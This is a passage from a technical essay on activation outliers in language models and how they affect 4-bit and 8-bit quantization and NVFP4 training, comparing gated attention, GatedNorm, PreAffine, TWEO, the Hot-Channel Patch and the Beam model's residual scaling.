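| Fixed scale on the down-projection only | 2.2% and 79.3% | 0.0% and 79.1% | 3.4% and 56.8% |

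Both models stay fairly close to their 16-bit scores with per-token scales, but the standard model can hardly retrieve anything with a fixed scale. Most of this damage would not have shown up on ordinary benchmarks, since the standard model's average over ten of them fell only from 51.6% to 48.5%.

The last row shows that the problem is in the final matrix of the feed-forward block, $W_{\text{down}}$. This makes sense because the matrix's input is the product of two projections, not a normalized vector, so the $\sqrt d$ limit doesn't apply.

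Smaller activations don't help with every format. Some methods store only the weights in 4 bits and leave the activations in 16, so their range matters much less. With one of these methods, V-scale scored 85.2% on the harder single-fact test, compared with 96.2% for the standard model.

### Four-bit versions of the gated models

Qiu and colleagues converted their 24.6-billion-parameter hybrid to W4A4 after training. They used NVFP4 with an extra scale per token, and set SmoothQuant's factors from 4,096 sample sequences. All three versions of the model have gated attention. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

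| Model | 16-bit | W4A4 | W4A4 with SmoothQuant | Change with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 | −1.48 |
| With PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 | −2.76 |
| With GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 | −1.23 |

The model with GatedNorm, the gate after RMSNorm, loses the least at 4 bits and still scores higher than the 16-bit baseline. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to smoother activations, because the gate tends to multiply dimensions with large entries by smaller values. SmoothQuant adds only 0.13 points to this model's score, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the others, as expected if there is less left to smooth.

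But GatedNorm's robustness advantage over gated attention alone comes entirely from one benchmark, the multilingual mathematics test MGSM. With SmoothQuant, the baseline loses 6.7 points on MGSM and the GatedNorm model loses 3.7. Over the other ten benchmarks, the baseline loses an average of 0.95 points and the GatedNorm model 0.99. The GatedNorm model is better at 4 bits mostly because it was already better at 16 bits.

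PreAffine's larger loss is more convincing, since it still averages 2.3 points when MGSM is excluded. PreAffine halves the largest value in the residual stream, but the outlier reappears inside RMSNorm, whose output is the input to the 4-bit multiplication. Qiu and colleagues compare this to SmoothQuant, which also moves outliers without removing them.

The outlier may do more harm in this model because the gain applied to it is larger. The baseline's gain of 0.004 limits the outlier to 0.18 after RMSNorm, while the gain of 0.06 on PreAffine's amplified dimension allows up to 2.7, which would coarsen the grid for the whole block. That can be only part of the explanation, because a single large dimension affects just the 15 others in its block. Measuring the rounding error at each layer's input would show where the rest of the loss comes from.

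### Training in 4 bits

Low precision now matters most in training, where it offers the largest savings. Training in low precision is harder than converting a finished model because rounding errors enter the gradients as well as the outputs and can accumulate over trillions of tokens. The outliers also move between dimensions early in training, so engineers can't measure them once and keep the same scaling factors.

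*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a model with 12 billion parameters that NVIDIA trained on 10 trillion tokens. The recipe leaves the outliers in place and limits the damage they do:

- About 16% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in 16 bits.
- Weights share scales over squares of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights.
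- Gradients round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct.
- Random rotations of size 16 spread out large values in the multiplication that computes the weight gradients.

That last multiplication sums over tokens instead of dimensions, so each block holds 16 tokens' values in a single dimension. This reverses which kind of outlier does more harm. A massive activation spoils the values of 15 neighbouring tokens, while a residual sink fills whole blocks with large values of similar size and does little harm. This may partly explain why rotation helped in that multiplication but had no measurable benefit in the forward pass.

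The loss stayed within 1% of that of an 8-bit model for most of training, and the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate fell. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 62.58%, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model, though the average on coding tests was 2.9 points lower. Training diverged when the researchers put every linear layer in 4 bits, and they traced the failure to the last few layers.

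Dong and colleagues protect particular channels instead. Once the drifting spikes have settled into fixed hot channels, their Hot-Channel Patch picks the channels with the largest rounding errors and adds the lost remainders back as extra columns in the same multiplication. If rounding changes the activations by $\Delta X$ and the weights by $\Delta W$, the patched product for those channels is

$$W^\top X-\Delta W^\top\Delta X$$

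If rounding makes an activation and a weight each 10% too large, their product is 21% too large. With the patch, the product is only 1% too small.

In a linear-attention model with 1.3 billion parameters, the patch reduced the loss gap to 16-bit training from 0.94% to 0.59%. It made training 8.6% slower than ordinary NVFP4 in this model and 12.9% slower in a softmax model. The improvement in loss is 0.008, less than the typical difference between two identical runs in Verma's much shorter experiments. The benchmark scores don't show whether the improvement is real. One Qwen3 model averaged 38.5% with the full recipe and 32.1% in 16 bits, and lower precision is unlikely to have caused a gain that large.

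Short training runs are a problem for this whole line of research. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 1 trillion tokens and found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Dong and colleagues stopped at 60 billion, before the ranking settled in that study.

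The best recipe in the longer comparison combines larger rotations, a more accurate way of keeping gradients unbiased, and a choice between two scales for each block. Its final loss was less than 0.81% above the 16-bit loss in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and less than 1.2% above it in an ordinary model with 8 billion. These gaps are 0.36 and 0.24 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, which is more than the variation among three repeated runs.

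Even this recipe needs the last 15% of the network kept in 16 bits. Without this, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues suspect that 4 bits can't represent something these layers need, however well the recipe controls rounding errors. Outliers may be involved, since Dong and colleagues found that large values tend to build up in the last few layers. But nobody has shown that removing them would make full 4-bit training stable.

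These NVIDIA models also combine a few attention layers with Mamba layers, which have no softmax. The 8-billion-parameter model has only four attention layers out of 52. Massive activations depend largely on softmax attention, so an ordinary transformer may be harder to train in 4 bits.

### Preventing outliers during training

*TWEO* (Liang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that penalizes extreme activations, which reduced the largest values from over 10,000 to under 20. Language and image models then trained entirely in 8 bits where standard 8-bit training collapsed, with results comparable to 16-bit training and 36% higher throughput. The trained language models also worked with a single fixed activation scale, the setting that broke the standard model in the V-scale experiment.

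Liang and colleagues describe extreme outliers as a training artifact caused by nearly parallel directions in the weight matrices, regardless of the data. This fits the squaring effect in SwiGLU blocks, which amplifies activations more strongly as the block's two projections align. Their account explains how a model produces outliers, but the outliers could still have a function.

The result does weaken one argument for that use. Qiu and colleagues found that capping activations at 100 made training diverge, yet a penalty that brings them below 20 is apparently harmless. A cap can block the weights' gradients, while a penalty lets the weights adjust gradually. The divergence may therefore come more from the method of capping than from a need for values above 100. However, rescaling could still work under either a penalty or a cap if the ordinary values shrink too.

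Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that limits the residual stream by design. Beam uses sandwich normalization. Its developers still saw large outliers after the attention blocks, so they added gated attention, with gates that start almost closed at about 0.08. They had also tried learned attention sinks, which worked less well. Finally, Beam divides the sum of the first $n$ block outputs $h_t$ by $\sqrt n$:

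$$x_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t$$

If the block outputs are unrelated and each has size 1, an ordinary residual stream reaches size 10 after 100 blocks, while this one stays at 1. The division keeps numbers within a format's range, but it shrinks outliers and ordinary values by the same factor. How well values fit on a 4-bit grid depends only on their relative sizes, so the division doesn't improve the fit. Only the gates and the extra normalization could do that.

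Reflection trained Beam mainly in 16 bits, with the residual stream in 32, and quantized it afterwards. The average score over 22 benchmarks rose by 0.03 points in 8 bits and fell by 0.45 points in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The NVFP4 version converts only the expert feed-forward blocks and leaves attention in 16 bits. It is hard to know how much of this robustness comes from these design features without a comparison model that lacks them.

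### Keep, protect or design out

Once a model has been trained, the best choice is to protect its outliers. Deleting them can make the model unusable, while per-token and per-block scales preserve most of its accuracy with little overhead.

There is a good case for designing new models to avoid massive activations. Gated attention, V-scale and the TWEO penalty all shrink these activations with little or no loss in quality, and the models can then use much lower-precision number formats. The case for removing residual sinks is weaker, because a small normalization gain can already let them be quantized with little error, and the evidence that GatedNorm adds robustness comes from a single benchmark.

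It is still unclear whether designing a model to avoid outliers works better in 4-bit training than protecting them, because the two approaches were tested in separate experiments. The most useful test would be to train the same softmax transformer in NVFP4 with and without gates, for well over 150 billion tokens, and see whether the gated version still needs its 16-bit layers.
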